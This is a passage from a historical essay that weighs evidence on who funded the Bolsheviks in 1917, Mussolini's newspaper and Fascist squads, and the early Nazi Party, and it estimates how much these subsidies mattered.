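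A sponsor with enough recipients will probably have a winner to point to even if its money is useless. Suppose it backs twelve movements, each of which has an 8 per cent chance of taking power with or without help. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.92¹² ≈ 0.63.

Finland, Ukraine and Georgia all declared independence between December 1917 and May 1918. Years of German money had produced no rising in any of them. The collapse of the Russian state explains the timing much better than the subsidies do.

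Zimmermann would not have been troubled by the list of failures. In March 1917, by then foreign secretary, he told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany had spent many hundreds of millions on such activity all over the world, with some successes, and naturally had to expect a certain percentage of failures. On this view a sponsor needs only one success. Germany's war cost about 100 million marks a day on average, so the 382 million paid for less than four days of fighting. If getting Russia out of the war was worth a hundred days of fighting, or 10 billion marks, then the Russian allocation was a good bet as long as it raised the chance of that by

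40.6 million ÷ 10 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

This is a fairly convincing defence of the policy. It also means that a sensible sponsor will pay even when it expects its money to do very little, so Germany's payments are almost no evidence of how much the money achieved.

The argument assumes that a failed scheme loses only the money spent on it. Zimmermann was talking to the ambassador because another of his schemes had just gone wrong. In a telegram in January, he had offered Mexico an alliance and the return of the territory it lost in 1848 if the United States entered the war. British codebreakers read the telegram, American newspapers published it on 1 March, and the anger it caused helped bring the United States into the war five weeks later.

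## German transit and German money for the Bolsheviks in 1917

When the tsar fell in March 1917, Lenin was living in Zurich, cut off from Russia by the war. The Allies controlled the long route home through France, Britain and the North Sea, and Germany lay across the short route to Scandinavia. Lenin considered wearing a wig and travelling on a comrade's passport, posing as a deaf and mute Swedish sailor, and hiring an aeroplane. On 23 March he wrote that perhaps neither England nor Germany would let him through.

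### The train

Julius Martov, the Menshevik who had attacked the Bolsheviks over the Schmidt money, proposed the plan that got Lenin home. On 19 March he suggested to a meeting of anti-war Russian socialists in Bern that Germany should let the exiles cross its territory in exchange for German civilians interned in Russia. Senn's *New Documents on Lenin's Departure from Switzerland, 1917* shows that Lenin had already been hoping for a similar plan. Before the meeting, Lenin had written to his friend Inessa Armand to ask whether some Russian who supported the war could suggest it publicly, because he did not dare to.

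The Swiss socialist Robert Grimm took the proposal to Switzerland's foreign minister, who sounded out the Germans. They agreed quickly and offered to let the exiles travel "on credit", before Russia had promised to release anyone. Most of the exiles wanted Petrograd's approval first, because a favour from the enemy would look like treason. Lenin refused to wait. He told one of the other groups' leaders that people would end up condemning those who stayed behind. On 2 April those leaders, including Martov, called his decision "a political error".

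Fritz Platten, another Swiss socialist, agreed on 3 April to negotiate for Lenin and went to the German minister in Bern the next day. His main terms were that

- he alone would deal with German officials during the journey,
- nobody would enter the carriage without his permission or check the passengers' papers,
- Germany would take passengers whatever they thought of the war,
- they would pay the ordinary fares, and
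- once home, they would press for the release of interned Germans and Austrians.

The Germans accepted. About 32 people left Zurich on 9 April, including 19 Bolsheviks, six members of the Jewish Bund and two small children. Their "sealed" carriage was sealed mainly in a legal sense. The Germans locked three of its four outer doors, and two German officers rode at one end, behind a chalk line on the corridor floor that the passengers treated as a border. These arrangements let Lenin say he had crossed Germany without dealing with Germans. The travellers paid their fares from party funds and loans, with help from Swiss socialists, so the journey cost the German government almost nothing.

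Rumours of a secret bargain began at once, and they had some basis. In late March Georg Sklarz, a businessman who worked for German military intelligence, had met Lenin's follower Mieczysław Broński in Zurich. Lenin wrote on 28 and 30 March that he would not work with Sklarz. That September the exiles still in Switzerland set up a commission to investigate. Its five voting members came from four parties, and only one was a Bolshevik. After a month of hearings they reported finding no secret arrangement, though they declined to judge the talks between Broński and Sklarz. The commission could not see the German files, but most of its members had no reason to protect Lenin.

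Lenin reached Petrograd on 16 April. A German agent in Stockholm soon reported that Lenin was working exactly as Germany would wish. Two more trains followed, carrying Martov and many other socialists who were not Bolsheviks. *The Bolsheviks' "German Gold" Revisited* (Lyandres, 1995) puts the total for all three trains at about 650 people, so Lenin's party made up roughly one in twenty of the passengers. Taking one of these trains therefore proves little about whether a passenger was receiving German money.

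### What Lenin gained by not waiting

Martov reached Petrograd on 22 May, 36 days after Lenin. Lenin used those weeks to change Bolshevik policy. Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin, who were editing *Pravda* when Lenin arrived, had given the Provisional Government conditional support. The day after his return, Lenin demanded that the party oppose the government and call for power to pass to the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The party's Petrograd committee voted against him by 13 to 2, but within about three weeks a national party conference had adopted most of his programme.

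Lenin might have managed the same in June, since many Bolsheviks in the factory districts already agreed with him. Germany also let Martov's train through, so comparing the two arrivals measures only what Lenin gained by going first. Judging the effect of German help as a whole requires a harder comparison, with what would have happened if Germany had let nobody through.

The Allies would have delayed Lenin's return. The British took Leon Trotsky off a ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and held him for a month, so he reached Petrograd only in mid-May. At the exiles' meeting of 2 April, one speaker reported a French official's remark that the Allies would not stop exiles going home, but that checking their identities would take until June at least. Lenin worried the Allies more than most exiles did. Senn cites British diplomatic papers from Stockholm, where an informant called him "a most dangerous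 man". The Allied ministers there discussed stopping him even after he had crossed Germany, but dropped the idea because it might make matters worse.

Without German help, Lenin would probably have arrived in the summer, or possibly spent part of it in a British camp. A summer arrival would still have given him months in Russia before November. That autumn he pushed the Central Committee into voting for an armed rising, against the opposition of Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, two of his closest colleagues, and it is hard to see who else would have done so. His absence for the whole year would have changed far more than a ten-week delay, and we cannot tell which of these the German government prevented.

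Lenin's journey was support in kind that only Germany could supply quickly, and the Bolsheviks had no substitute for him. A crowd met him at the station, so only the effect of this help is in dispute. It is uncertain whether the Bolsheviks received the German money at all.

### The minister's telegram

On 3 April 1917, while Platten was agreeing to act for Lenin, the German Treasury approved five million marks for the Foreign Ministry to spend on political purposes in Russia. It approved another 15 million in November, but the Bolsheviks had just taken power, so this second sum cannot have helped them do so.

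The best-known German statement about the money is a telegram of 3 December 1917 from Richard von Kühlmann, the foreign secretary, to an official who was to pass it on to the Kaiser. The historian George Katkov published it in April 1956, and that month The Spectator (1956) described it as the first documentary proof that Germany had paid the Bolsheviks before they came to power. Kühlmann wrote that the Bolsheviks had received "a steady flow of funds through various channels and under varying labels". He claimed that only then were they able to build up *Pravda*, conduct energetic propaganda and broaden their party's originally narrow base.

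The Spectator's columnist assumed that Kühlmann told the Kaiser the truth. This is plausible, because Kühlmann ran the ministry that paid out the money, was writing in secret, and had no need to invent payments that a subordinate could have denied. The telegram is good evidence that the ministry had sent money that it believed was reaching the Bolsheviks.

Kühlmann's account is much weaker evidence that the money worked. He wanted the Kaiser to support quick peace talks with the new Russian government, and presenting that government as a German achievement helped his case. He had been foreign secretary only since August, so most of the events he described had happened under Zimmermann. He was also wrong, or at least careless, about *Pravda*, which German money may have enlarged but did not create. The Bolsheviks had founded the paper in 1912, sold about 40,000 copies a day before the war,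 and reopened it on 18 March 1917, four weeks before Lenin's return.

The largest figure in circulation came from Eduard Bernstein, a veteran German Social Democrat who had worked briefly at the Treasury after the war. In January 1921 he wrote in the party newspaper *Vorwärts* that Lenin and his comrades had received more than 50 million gold marks from the Kaiser's government. He said his sources were reliable but published no documents. That is more than the Foreign Ministry had allocated to all its Russian schemes by the end of January 1918. Bernstein may have been counting money from the army, or the further 40 million marks that the government set aside for Russia in the summer of 1918. In either case, his figure cannot be taken as the Bolsheviks' income before November 1917.

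### The accusation of July 1917

Russians were arguing about German money for the Bolsheviks long before anyone opened the German files. In mid-July 1917 armed soldiers, sailors and workers filled the streets of Petrograd, many of them demanding that the soviets take power. On the evening of 17 July Pavel Pereverzev, the minister of justice, released a statement accusing the Bolshevik leaders of treason. The next morning a newspaper printed it under the headline "Lenin, Hanecki & Co. Spies".

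Hanecki was the party name of Jakub Fürstenberg, a Polish Bolshevik who was Lenin's chief representative in Stockholm. According to the accusation, money travelled from Berlin to Stockholm, where Fürstenberg and Parvus sent it on to Mieczysław Kozłowski, a Bolshevik lawyer in Petrograd, and Evgeniia Sumenson, who handled Fürstenberg's business there. The government's evidence included a statement from Ermolenko, a junior officer back from a German prison camp, who claimed that German intelligence officers had told him Lenin worked for them. The government also had telegrams between Petrograd and Stockholm, full of references to money, which Russian counterintelligence took to be in code.

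French intelligence had first brought such telegrams to the government's attention. On 7 July most of the ministers decided that the telegrams were not enough to justify charges. Pereverzev released the material anyway and arranged for Grigory Aleksinsky, a former Bolshevik, to put his name to it. Lyandres argues that Pereverzev had been preparing this for weeks and used the July rising as an excuse. He lost his job over the release, but the government then had to prosecute. The trial was due to begin around the time the Bolsheviks overthrew the government.

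### Sixty-six telegrams

For decades, historians relied on 29 of the telegrams, which Boris Nikitin, the former head of Petrograd counterintelligence, had printed in his memoirs from notes he took in 1917. Lyandres found the complete set of 66, the basis of the government's case, in the papers of the Russian military attaché in Copenhagen. He identified the people and firms in them and checked them against police and court records in several countries.

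Counterintelligence officers had chosen the telegrams by the correspondents' names, with little regard to content. Fürstenberg sent or received 47 of the 66, and most of the others involved people who corresponded with him. The method was so crude that the larger batch from which the officers picked the 66 included a telegram from a journalist, Ilya Trotsky, only because of his surname.

The telegrams mention sums of up to 100,000 roubles at a time, but Lyandres found that the money went from Petrograd to Stockholm, the opposite of the direction alleged. Fürstenberg's company shipped goods to Petrograd, agents sold them there, and Sumenson sent the proceeds to a bank in Stockholm. None of the 66 telegrams records a transfer of funds from Stockholm to Petrograd.

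The suspected code words also have ordinary explanations. Sumenson complained in one telegram that "Nestle sends no flour". The company was an agent for Nestlé, the Swiss food manufacturer, which was exporting flour to Russia, but several writers took the complaint as a request for cash. In another telegram, Fürstenberg and a colleague asked how long their telegrams for *Pravda* should be. Both men wrote for the paper and wanted to know how many words it could use, but investigators thought they were asking how much money to send.

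Parvus founded the Trading and Export Company, a real but not very respectable business, in Copenhagen in the summer of 1915, and Fürstenberg managed it. The war had cut off Russia's supply of German medicines, thermometers and contraceptives, so dealers passed them through a chain of Scandinavian middlemen until the paperwork no longer showed their origin. Sklarz, who later approached Broński, put up half the capital from April 1916. The German authorities overlooked his breaches of their export rules, and military intelligence helped him get permits in return for information. Leonid Krasin, who had helped make the bombs for the Tiflis robbery, was also a partner.

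By 1917 the business was in trouble. The Danes had arrested Fürstenberg in January for exporting medical goods without a licence and made him leave the country. Then the rouble fell and payments from Russia slowed. In the first of the 66 telegrams, sent in early May, Fürstenberg told Sumenson in Petrograd that he urgently needed money, which would be unusual if he were sending large sums there.

This argument has a gap, because a sponsor can send goods instead of money. If Germany had supplied Fürstenberg with cheap medicines, Sumenson could have sold them for roubles and given some of the proceeds to the party, and no bank would have recorded a transfer from abroad. Some historians have proposed that the company's profits financed the Bolsheviks in this way.

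The court records are evidence against large-scale German funding of the Bolsheviks. The Provisional Government's investigators examined Sumenson's business accounts and concluded that her dealings for Fürstenberg were purely commercial. They found that Kozłowski had received a total of 23,424 roubles during 1916 and 1917, which they recorded as fees for his legal work. They reached these findings even though they had good reason to want a different answer. But they had not dropped the prosecution, and bank records and telegrams would not reveal cash carried by courier.

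### Carl Moor's money

One payment did reach a Bolshevik organisation, from Carl Moor, an elderly Swiss socialist who had often helped Russian exiles and who was a paid German agent by the summer of 1917. In May he had discussed with German officials in Bern how to fund the peace movement in Russia. They concluded that the donor should be someone whose wealth would arouse no suspicion, and that the money should come in cash, preferably Swiss francs. These precautions would have kept a payment out of the records that the Russian investigators were searching.

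In August Moor offered money to the party's Foreign Bureau in Stockholm, the small office that Fürstenberg ran with two colleagues. The Central Committee declined the offer, according to its published minutes. Lyandres found in party records recently declassified by the Russian authorities that the bureau nevertheless received a sum then worth 230,000 marks. The bureau spent it on a conference of anti-war socialists in Stockholm that September, and none of it reached the party in Petrograd. As of 1995, this was the only German payment to the Bolsheviks before November 1917 that he could document.

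Moor said his money came from an inheritance, so the Bolsheviks may not have known where it came from, though they had good reason to suspect him. Anyone who trusted the published minutes would have concluded that the party took no money.

### The dispute since 1990

In his 1990 history of the revolution, Richard Pipes accepted that German funds had reached Lenin through Parvus and Fürstenberg's business. Dmitri Volkogonov, a Russian general with unusual access to Soviet archives, took a similar view in his 1994 biography of Lenin. Lyandres objects that Pipes relied almost entirely on Nikitin, and that Volkogonov took his reading of the telegrams from older Western books and treated some of the forged Sisson documents as genuine.

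Some historians had relied on Austrian and German diplomats in Copenhagen, who reported that Parvus's company was passing subsidies to the Bolsheviks. Lyandres argues that much of what these diplomats knew came from Russian newspapers after the July accusation, so their dispatches may only repeat the accusation rather than confirm it independently.

The argument intensified at the centenary. *Was Lenin a German Agent?*, an essay by the historian Sean McMeekin published in the *New York Times* in June 2017, said that Lenin had returned with the obvious cooperation of the German High Command. In his book of the same year, *The Russian Revolution*, McMeekin used testimony about Sumenson from two men. Nikitin claimed that she had confessed to passing money to Kozłowski, and Alexander Kerensky, who led the Provisional Government from July 1917, recalled documents that recorded a withdrawal of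 750,000 roubles from her account at the Siberian Bank.

Both men were writing after the Bolsheviks had driven them from power, and both had been publicly committed to the charge since 1917. Even if they remembered correctly, the testimony proves less than it seems to. The investigators also found that Kozłowski had received only 23,424 roubles over two years. Somebody who regularly sends suppliers 100,000 roubles at a time will withdraw large sums, and eight such payments would more than account for the 750,000.

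The fullest reply to McMeekin came from a Trotskyist website, in North's (2017) *Professor Sean McMeekin and the construction of a historical lie (Part II)*. North objected to a footnote in which McMeekin cited Lyandres to support the claim that most historians had until then thought these matters must remain obscure for lack of evidence from Russian archives. Lyandres had actually concluded that the telegrams and the investigation's own records did not support the charge. North is right about this, and it is a serious fault in McMeekin's book. Lyandres told the website in 2017 that he had seen nothing new that would change his mind.

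But North goes further than his source. He treats the idea of German funding as a slander, and his article does not mention Moor's payment. Lyandres wrote that he did not deny that the Bolsheviks received German financial help. He thought the Foreign Ministry's documents showed substantial allocations for them. He also thought any money had probably come through intermediaries outside the banks, though he had no direct evidence that Parvus's agents had carried it. The historian Rex Wade, whose 1996 review North quotes with approval, summed up the finding as that no German money came by the presumed Parvus route in 1917.

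Other writers continued to treat the payments as fact. Catherine Merridale's centenary essay was excerpted in e-flux's *How German Condoms Funded the Russian Revolution* (2017), a title that fits the company's trade in contraceptives but goes further than the accounts support. Le Blanc (2017), in *Was George Washington a French agent?*, asked whether the charge against Lenin could also be made against other revolutionaries. The question is fair, because a movement can take a foreign government's help without taking its orders. But the comparison does not show that the Bolsheviks were unaided, since Washington himself had French money, muskets and a fleet.

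Germany most likely sent money intended for the Bolsheviks, and some of it probably arrived by routes that left few records. The amount is unknown. Figures in the tens of millions come either from the sums Germany set aside or from a claim by Eduard Bernstein.

### What the money could have changed

By the summer the Bolshevik press was large. *Pravda* was printing about 90,000 copies a day, and the party had around 40 newspapers with a combined daily run of some 320,000. Pipes and others have asked how a poor party could afford this. Newspapers also bring in money, however. If *Pravda* sold 90,000 copies at five kopecks, it took in

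90,000 × 0.05 = 4,500 roubles a day,

or about 340,000 roubles over three months of 25 issues each, before paying for paper, printing and sellers.

At the pre-war exchange rate, Moor's 230,000 marks were worth about 106,000 roubles, less than a month of *Pravda*'s sales, and the party spent them in Stockholm. The five million marks that the Treasury approved in April were worth about 2.3 million roubles, nearly seven times the paper's sales for three months. These comparisons are rough because both currencies had fallen by 1917. The missing evidence matters because most of the April allocation could have paid for a great deal of printing, while sums like Moor's would have made little difference to the party.

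The Bolsheviks also raised money openly. In April *Pravda* asked its readers for 75,000 roubles to buy a printing press, and workers and soldiers sent in roughly that amount within weeks. The published lists of donors don't rule out German money, because a secret gift could easily be hidden in a public collection. But the party had plenty of possible donors. By its own generous count, it grew from about 24,000 members in March to 80,000 in May and 240,000 in August. By May it was too large for German funds to count as early money.

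The timing of the Bolsheviks' success is the best argument against German money having had a large effect. If Sumenson was the channel, it closed on 18 July, when the police arrested her. The government shut *Pravda* the same week, and the party had to publish it under other names. Yet the Bolshevik share of the vote in Moscow elections rose from about 11 per cent in early July to about 51 per cent in early October. A failed military offensive, rising prices and General Lavr Kornilov's attempted coup in September explain that swing better than any subsidy. German money may still have paid for newspapers and organisers in the spring, who then made use of the discontent in the autumn.

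The accusation harmed the party for several weeks. Regiments that had stayed neutral turned against the Bolsheviks after hearing the claim that Lenin was a spy. Police arrested Trotsky, Kamenev and Alexandra Kollontai. Lenin and Zinoviev went into hiding, and Lenin spent most of the next three months in Finland. Lenin wrote to Fürstenberg demanding that he publish and explain every telegram, but Fürstenberg did not. Lyandres thinks this was because an honest account would have cleared the party of taking German money through the company but also revealed that men close to Lenin were in business with German agents.

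Kerensky needed the left's support against General Kornilov, so his government began releasing the Bolsheviks it had jailed. Sumenson left prison on bail in early October and then disappears from the historical record.

### Brest-Litovsk

Germany got most of what it wanted from Russia. The Bolsheviks proposed peace the day after they seized power, and the two sides signed an armistice in December. But the new government did not simply obey Germany. Trotsky dragged out the talks, hoping for a revolution in Germany, then announced that Russia would stop fighting without signing a treaty. The German army advanced again until Lenin persuaded his colleagues to give in. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March 1918, Russia gave up Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, which together held about a third of its population and most of its coal mines.

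The German army moved more than forty divisions west and attacked in France on 21 March 1918, but the offensive failed. About a million German soldiers had to stay in the east to hold the conquered land, and Ukraine supplied much less grain than Berlin had expected. Germany signed an armistice with the Allies in November, eight months after the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and the Bolsheviks cancelled the treaty two days later.

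The peace had also given the Soviet government an embassy in Berlin. Its ambassador, Adolf Joffe, used it to supply German revolutionaries with leaflets and money, and after the Kaiser fell he boasted that he had helped pay for their weapons.

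## Who paid for Mussolini's newspaper and squads

In the autumn of 1914, a few months before Parvus took his plan to the Germans, Benito Mussolini was editing *Avanti!*, the Italian Socialist Party's daily, in Milan. Italy was neutral, and the party wanted it to stay neutral. On 18 October Mussolini published an article attacking absolute neutrality, and two days later he resigned. He launched his own pro-war daily, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, on 15 November. The Socialists expelled him that month and asked who was paying for the new paper.

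### What a newspaper cost

Mussolini had no job and could not have paid for his newspaper himself. Two years earlier his family had struggled to find 1,000 lire for a year's rent, roughly what an Italian industrial worker earned in a year. Giuseppe Pontremoli, a businessman, advanced 20,000 lire towards a rotary press, or about 20 years' wages. A new daily also had to pay for premises, newsprint, printers, journalists and telegrams before it had many readers or advertisers. If the paper lost 500 lire a day over its first hundred issues, which is only a guess at the scale, it needed another 50,000 lire, or 50 years' wages, which a large company could easily spare.

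Filippo Naldi, who edited the Bologna daily *Il Resto del Carlino*, connected Mussolini with his industrial backers. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Press/Journalism (Italy)* (2015), they included Giovanni Agnelli of the car maker Fiat and the Perrone family, who owned Ansaldo, a Genoese steel, shipbuilding and arms firm. Historians usually add Carlo Esterle of the Edison electricity company, the steelmaker Emanuele Parodi, and Emilio Bruzzone, who had interests in steel and sugar. Arms makers could expect orders if Italy entered the war, and a pro-war socialist daily might also split the Socialist Party, which would help employers even if Italy stayed out.

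Mussolini hid where the money came from. According to Sullivan (2017) in *Mussolini, Benito*, it came from industrialists, the French, Mussolini's wealthy lover Margherita Sarfatti and possibly Russian agents.

The French government wanted Italy as an ally, and it used socialists to carry money to Mussolini because they could approach him as comrades. The go-betweens usually named are Charles Dumas, who ran the office of the socialist minister Jules Guesde, and Marcel Cachin, a deputy who later helped found the French Communist Party. How much they brought is uncertain. Some historians date the French subsidies only from May 1915, the month Italy entered the war. If they are right, French money helped keep the newspaper going but cannot have launched it.

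### Whether the money changed his mind

The Socialists had good reason to be suspicious. Mussolini was still publicly defending neutrality in late September, but by mid-November he had a pro-war newspaper that he could not afford, and he would not explain how it was funded.

The evidence that Mussolini had already changed his mind is stronger. Sullivan recounts that in mid-September he told the staff of *Avanti!* that only war could bring revolution to Italy. On 7 October *Il Resto del Carlino* printed an open letter from Massimo Rocca, a pro-war anarchist, accusing him of privately favouring the war that his paper opposed. Naldi therefore had reason to think Mussolini was ready to switch. Mussolini also gave up a salary and one of the most powerful posts in his party. The historian Paul O'Brien argues that Mussolini had moved fully into the nationalist camp by September, according to *Paul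 O’Brien, Mussolini in the First World War*, CRID 14-18's review of O'Brien's 2005 book.

Somebody could have promised Mussolini money in August or early September and left no trace, but nobody has produced evidence of it. The backers most likely paid for a position he had already taken. But without their money, he would have had to write for someone else's newspaper, as other pro-war socialists did.

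Money may have influenced Mussolini more later in the war. O'Brien disagrees with Renzo De Felice, his standard Italian biographer, over whether Mussolini still belonged to the left during the campaign for intervention. If he did, as De Felice argues, much of his move to the right happened while Ansaldo was supporting him. In August 1918 *Il Popolo d'Italia* stopped calling itself a socialist daily and became the newspaper of "combatants and producers". The change suited Ansaldo, a large arms manufacturer, but it does not prove that Ansaldo bought it, because it also suited Mussolini, whose old party hated him and whose most promising readers were returning soldiers.

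### A hundred pounds a week

In October 1917 the Austrians and Germans broke the Italian front at Caporetto, and the Bolsheviks took power in Russia soon afterwards. Britain feared that Italy would leave the war too. Sir Samuel Hoare, a Conservative MP leading a British military mission in Italy, had the job of helping to prevent this, according to Cambridge University Library's *Samuel Hoare*. He authorised paying Mussolini £100 a week from that autumn for at least a year. The Cambridge historian Peter Martland found the details in Hoare's papers, according to History News Network's *Recruited by MI5*.

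If the pound bought about 40 lire in 1918 and an Italian industrial worker earned about 1,800 lire a year, both of them rough figures, a year of these payments comes to

100 × 52 × 40 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 116 wage-years.

Italy Magazine's *Tea with Mussolini* gives the average British wage as £1 a week, which would make Mussolini's £100 a week worth 100 wage-years a year, though that wage looks low for 1917. On either figure, he was getting somewhat less than the 144 wage-years a year that the Bolshevik leadership had planned to spend in 1909. Blitz Quotidiano called the sum small even for the time, while Martland, in Fox News' *Historian Mussolini paid well as British agent in WWI*, called it a lot to pay a journalist. It was certainly small for Britain, which by Martland's figure was spending £4 million a day on the war, so a year of Mussolini's pay equalled about two minutes of war spending.

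The payments are well attested, because Hoare also described them in his memoirs in 1954, when he had little to gain by inventing them. But both accounts come from the man who paid. The many press reports of 2009 all rely on Martland's discovery, so they add no independent evidence. We also do not know how Mussolini spent the money. Martland suspected that he spent much of it on his mistresses, but admitted that he had no proof.

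Mussolini had already supported the war for three years when the British paid him, so their money cannot have converted him to it. But it may have paid for something new, since Sullivan writes that the British were also paying him to organise attacks by veterans on peace demonstrations. According to Hoare, Mussolini promised that disabled veterans in Milan would break the heads of any pacifists who tried to hold street meetings. Less than two years later, his Fascists were attacking socialists in the same city.

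### Votes and landowners

Mussolini had owned a daily newspaper for more than four years when he founded the Fascist movement in March 1919. That autumn the paper raised nearly three million lire from the public for the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio, who had seized the Adriatic port of Fiume with a band of mutinous soldiers. Mussolini diverted a large sum from this fund to his own election campaign, and two of his journalists resigned and denounced him. Even with the newspaper, the diverted money and some wealthy friends, the Fascists won only about 4,800 votes in November.

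The Fascists' fortunes changed a year later in the countryside, though Mussolini had little to do with it. In the Po valley the socialist labourers' leagues controlled hiring, told landowners how many men to employ, and fined or boycotted those who refused. In the autumn of 1920 the landowners around Bologna gave in after a long strike, and the Socialists then won control of many town councils. On 21 November a gunfight broke out as Bologna's new council took office, and about ten people died. Over the following months armed Fascist squads burned league offices and cooperatives across the region, beat or killed socialist organisers, and forced councils to resign.

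Landowners paid for much of this. Their associations collected money from members, in some provinces at a fixed rate per hectare, and individual owners lent cars and lorries. Italo Balbo, a young veteran who took over the Fascists in Ferrara early in 1921, reportedly asked for 1,500 lire a month and a job as a bank inspector once the fight was over. If an industrial worker then earned about 5,000 lire a year, his pay came to

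1,500 × 12 ÷ 5,000 = 3.6 wage-years each year.

The movement grew from about 20,000 members at the end of 1920 to 187,588 in May 1921. It is hard to say how much of this growth the subsidies caused, because the squads' victories also attracted recruits, including small farmers who resented the leagues. But a squad needed fuel, weapons and men with time to spare, and few local Fascist groups could have paid for many expeditions from members' dues.

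The money also made the local leaders independent of Mussolini. In August 1921 he signed a truce with the Socialists, hoping to turn the movement into a respectable parliamentary party. Balbo and the other provincial leaders, who had their own funds and armed men, refused to obey. Mussolini resigned from the movement's executive, soon came back, and dropped the truce in November. His failure to persuade the movement to stop fighting suggests that he had not built it by persuasion.

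### Industrialists, bankers and dealers

Factory owners gave the Fascists more money after September 1920, when about half a million workers occupied factories and the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, refused to send in the army. Industrialists and banks gave mainly to the movement's headquarters and to the Fascists in their own cities. Many also supported other parties and would have been content with another Giolitti government.

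De Felice published the first systematic figures on the Fascists' income in 1964, using the party's central accounts. Those accounts show a good deal about funding from companies and banks, but not what share of the whole movement's support came from landowners, industrialists or members. The provincial groups raised and spent large sums themselves, and loans of lorries and donations of petrol never went through a treasurer in Milan. The central accounts alone therefore overstate the industrialists' share and understate the landowners'.

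Di Girolamo's *Affarismo e politica nel primo dopoguerra* draws attention to another group, the speculators who grew rich on war contracts and later on sales of army surplus. The historian Alessandra Staderini pointed out in 1979 that scholars had studied them much less than landowners and industrialists. The speculators had a motive beyond fear of socialism, because Giolitti had set up a parliamentary inquiry into wartime spending in 1920. Mussolini's government ended the inquiry soon after taking office. This fits the idea that profiteers were buying protection, but it does not show how much they paid.

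Ansaldo's fate suggests that no single company was essential to Mussolini by then. The firm had expanded recklessly during the war, and in December 1921 it brought down its lender, the Banca Italiana di Sconto. The Perrones lost control of Ansaldo, but Mussolini, their protégé, still became prime minister ten months after the bank failed.

### Lorries, rifles and arrests not made

The most valuable help probably came from officials, and little of it was cash. Army officers lent the squads lorries and gave them rifles and grenades, much as German officers helped the early Nazis with money. Policemen searched socialists for weapons and then stood aside when the Fascists arrived. In March 1921 the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti told parliament how lorryloads of armed men drove into villages at night and surrounded the homes of league organisers. Many prefects, who represented the government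 in the provinces, did nothing to stop the squads.

Historians often cite Interior Ministry figures on political violence between January and early May 1921. The police arrested 396 Fascists and reported another 878 for prosecution without holding them. For socialists the figures were 1,421 and 617. The police therefore arrested

396 ÷ 1,274 ≈ 31 per cent

of the Fascists they took action against, and about 70 per cent of the socialists. Some of this gap might reflect the seriousness of the charges. It still understates the bias, because it leaves out every attacker whom the police ignored.

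Two incidents show how much the Fascist squads depended on the authorities' tolerance. In July 1921 about 500 Fascists marched into Sarzana, in Liguria, to free imprisoned comrades. About a dozen policemen and soldiers opened fire, and the whole column fled. In Bologna the prefect, Cesare Mori, tried to enforce the law against both the Fascists and their opponents, until thousands of Fascists occupied the city in the spring of 1922 and demanded his removal. The government transferred him that summer.

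Giolitti put Fascist candidates on his government's list for the May 1921 election because he expected to tame them in parliament, and 35 of them won seats. Official tolerance of the Fascists came from thousands of officers, magistrates and policemen, not from one covert sponsor with a plan. Many of these officials hated the socialists, and some defied orders from Rome.

In October 1922 the Fascists gathered outside Rome in the rain, poorly armed and short of food. The garrison had about 28,000 troops. On the morning of the 28th, Prime Minister Luigi Facta asked King Victor Emmanuel III to sign a decree of martial law, and the king refused. His reasons are still disputed. He may have doubted the army's loyalty or feared a civil war. The next day he invited Mussolini to form a government.

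The Fascists' opponents might have stopped them in spite of the subsidies. A contributor to *Eutanasia della democrazia* argues that other outcomes were still possible in January 1921, and even after the march on Rome. He blames Fascism's rise on its opponents' mistakes as well as the complicity of officials and conservative allies. The Socialists had talked constantly of revolution without preparing one, and they split in January 1921, when the Communists left.

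Mussolini was close to penniless for a few weeks in the autumn of 1914, but the movement he founded in 1919 never was, because it started with his newspaper. Both he and the movement had help at every stage. The Socialists probably outspent him in 1919, when he was losing. They had 156 deputies after that year's election, a much bigger daily and close ties to a trade union confederation with more than a million members. By the time he was winning, landowners were paying for the squads and much of the state was helping them.

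## The Nazi Party's income and the dispute over big business

Adolf Hitler attended his first meeting of the German Workers' Party in Munich on 12 September 1919 as a soldier on duty. Captain Karl Mayr, who ran an army office that watched political groups, had sent him to report on it. By Hitler's own account, the party had only seven marks and fifty pfennigs in its cash box.

### Soldiers and admirers, 1919 to 1923

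Soldiers could not normally join political parties, but Mayr let Hitler join this one, and the army kept him on its payroll until the end of March 1920. He was still drawing army pay when he announced the party's programme to about 2,000 people in a beer hall that February. For six months, the army was in effect paying for a full-time speaker the party could not have afforded.

Hitler's speeches soon brought in money. The party usually charged one mark for admission, and in February 1921 more than 6,000 people came to hear him in a circus building. At that price, a crowd of that size would bring in more than 6,000 marks before the party paid for the hall. If a German worker then earned roughly 10,000 marks a year, that was more than half a year's wages.

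Meetings alone could not buy a newspaper. In December 1920 the party acquired the *Völkischer Beobachter*, a struggling racist paper in Munich, for 120,000 marks plus its debts. General Franz Ritter von Epp lent half the price from army funds, and Dietrich Eckart, a playwright who had become Hitler's patron, pledged his own property as security. The army's loan was worth

60,000 ÷ 10,000 = 6 wage-years,

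less than a third of what one businessman had advanced for Mussolini's printing press. It was early money of the most useful kind, because a small local party now had a newspaper, which it kept until 1945.

The army and police in Bavaria also helped the party in kind. Officers trained its stormtroopers, the SA, and Captain Ernst Röhm, who controlled hidden stores of weapons, supplied them with rifles. After Hitler's failed putsch in Munich in November 1923, a friendly court gave him the shortest sentence the law allowed for treason and declined to deport him to Austria, although he was still an Austrian citizen. He was free by Christmas 1924.

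Private donors included Edwin Bechstein, who owned a piano firm in Berlin. *Big Business* (Raico, 1985) also names the Pan-German League, an old nationalist lobby, and anti-Bolshevik Russian exiles. The historian James Joll, writing in *The New York Review of Books* in September 1985, thought that Bechstein and the Munich publisher Hugo Bruckmann gave mainly to please their wives, who adored Hitler, but he accepted that their money was crucial at a difficult moment.

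By 1923 the party had tens of thousands of members, but inflation was wiping out their dues, which made foreign currency especially valuable. A German worker's pay that year was worth perhaps 200 dollars, so even modest loans and gifts from abroad went a long way:

- Ernst Hanfstaengl, a Harvard graduate from a Munich family of art publishers, lent 1,000 dollars in March, or 5 wage-years, towards new presses for the *Völkischer Beobachter*.
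- Swiss sympathisers gave Hitler money when he visited Zurich in late August. Accounts put it at around 33,000 francs, or about 30 wage-years.
- Richard Frank, a Berlin coffee merchant, lent 60,000 Swiss francs in September, or about 54 wage-years. Hitler's security was jewellery that Helene Bechstein had given him.

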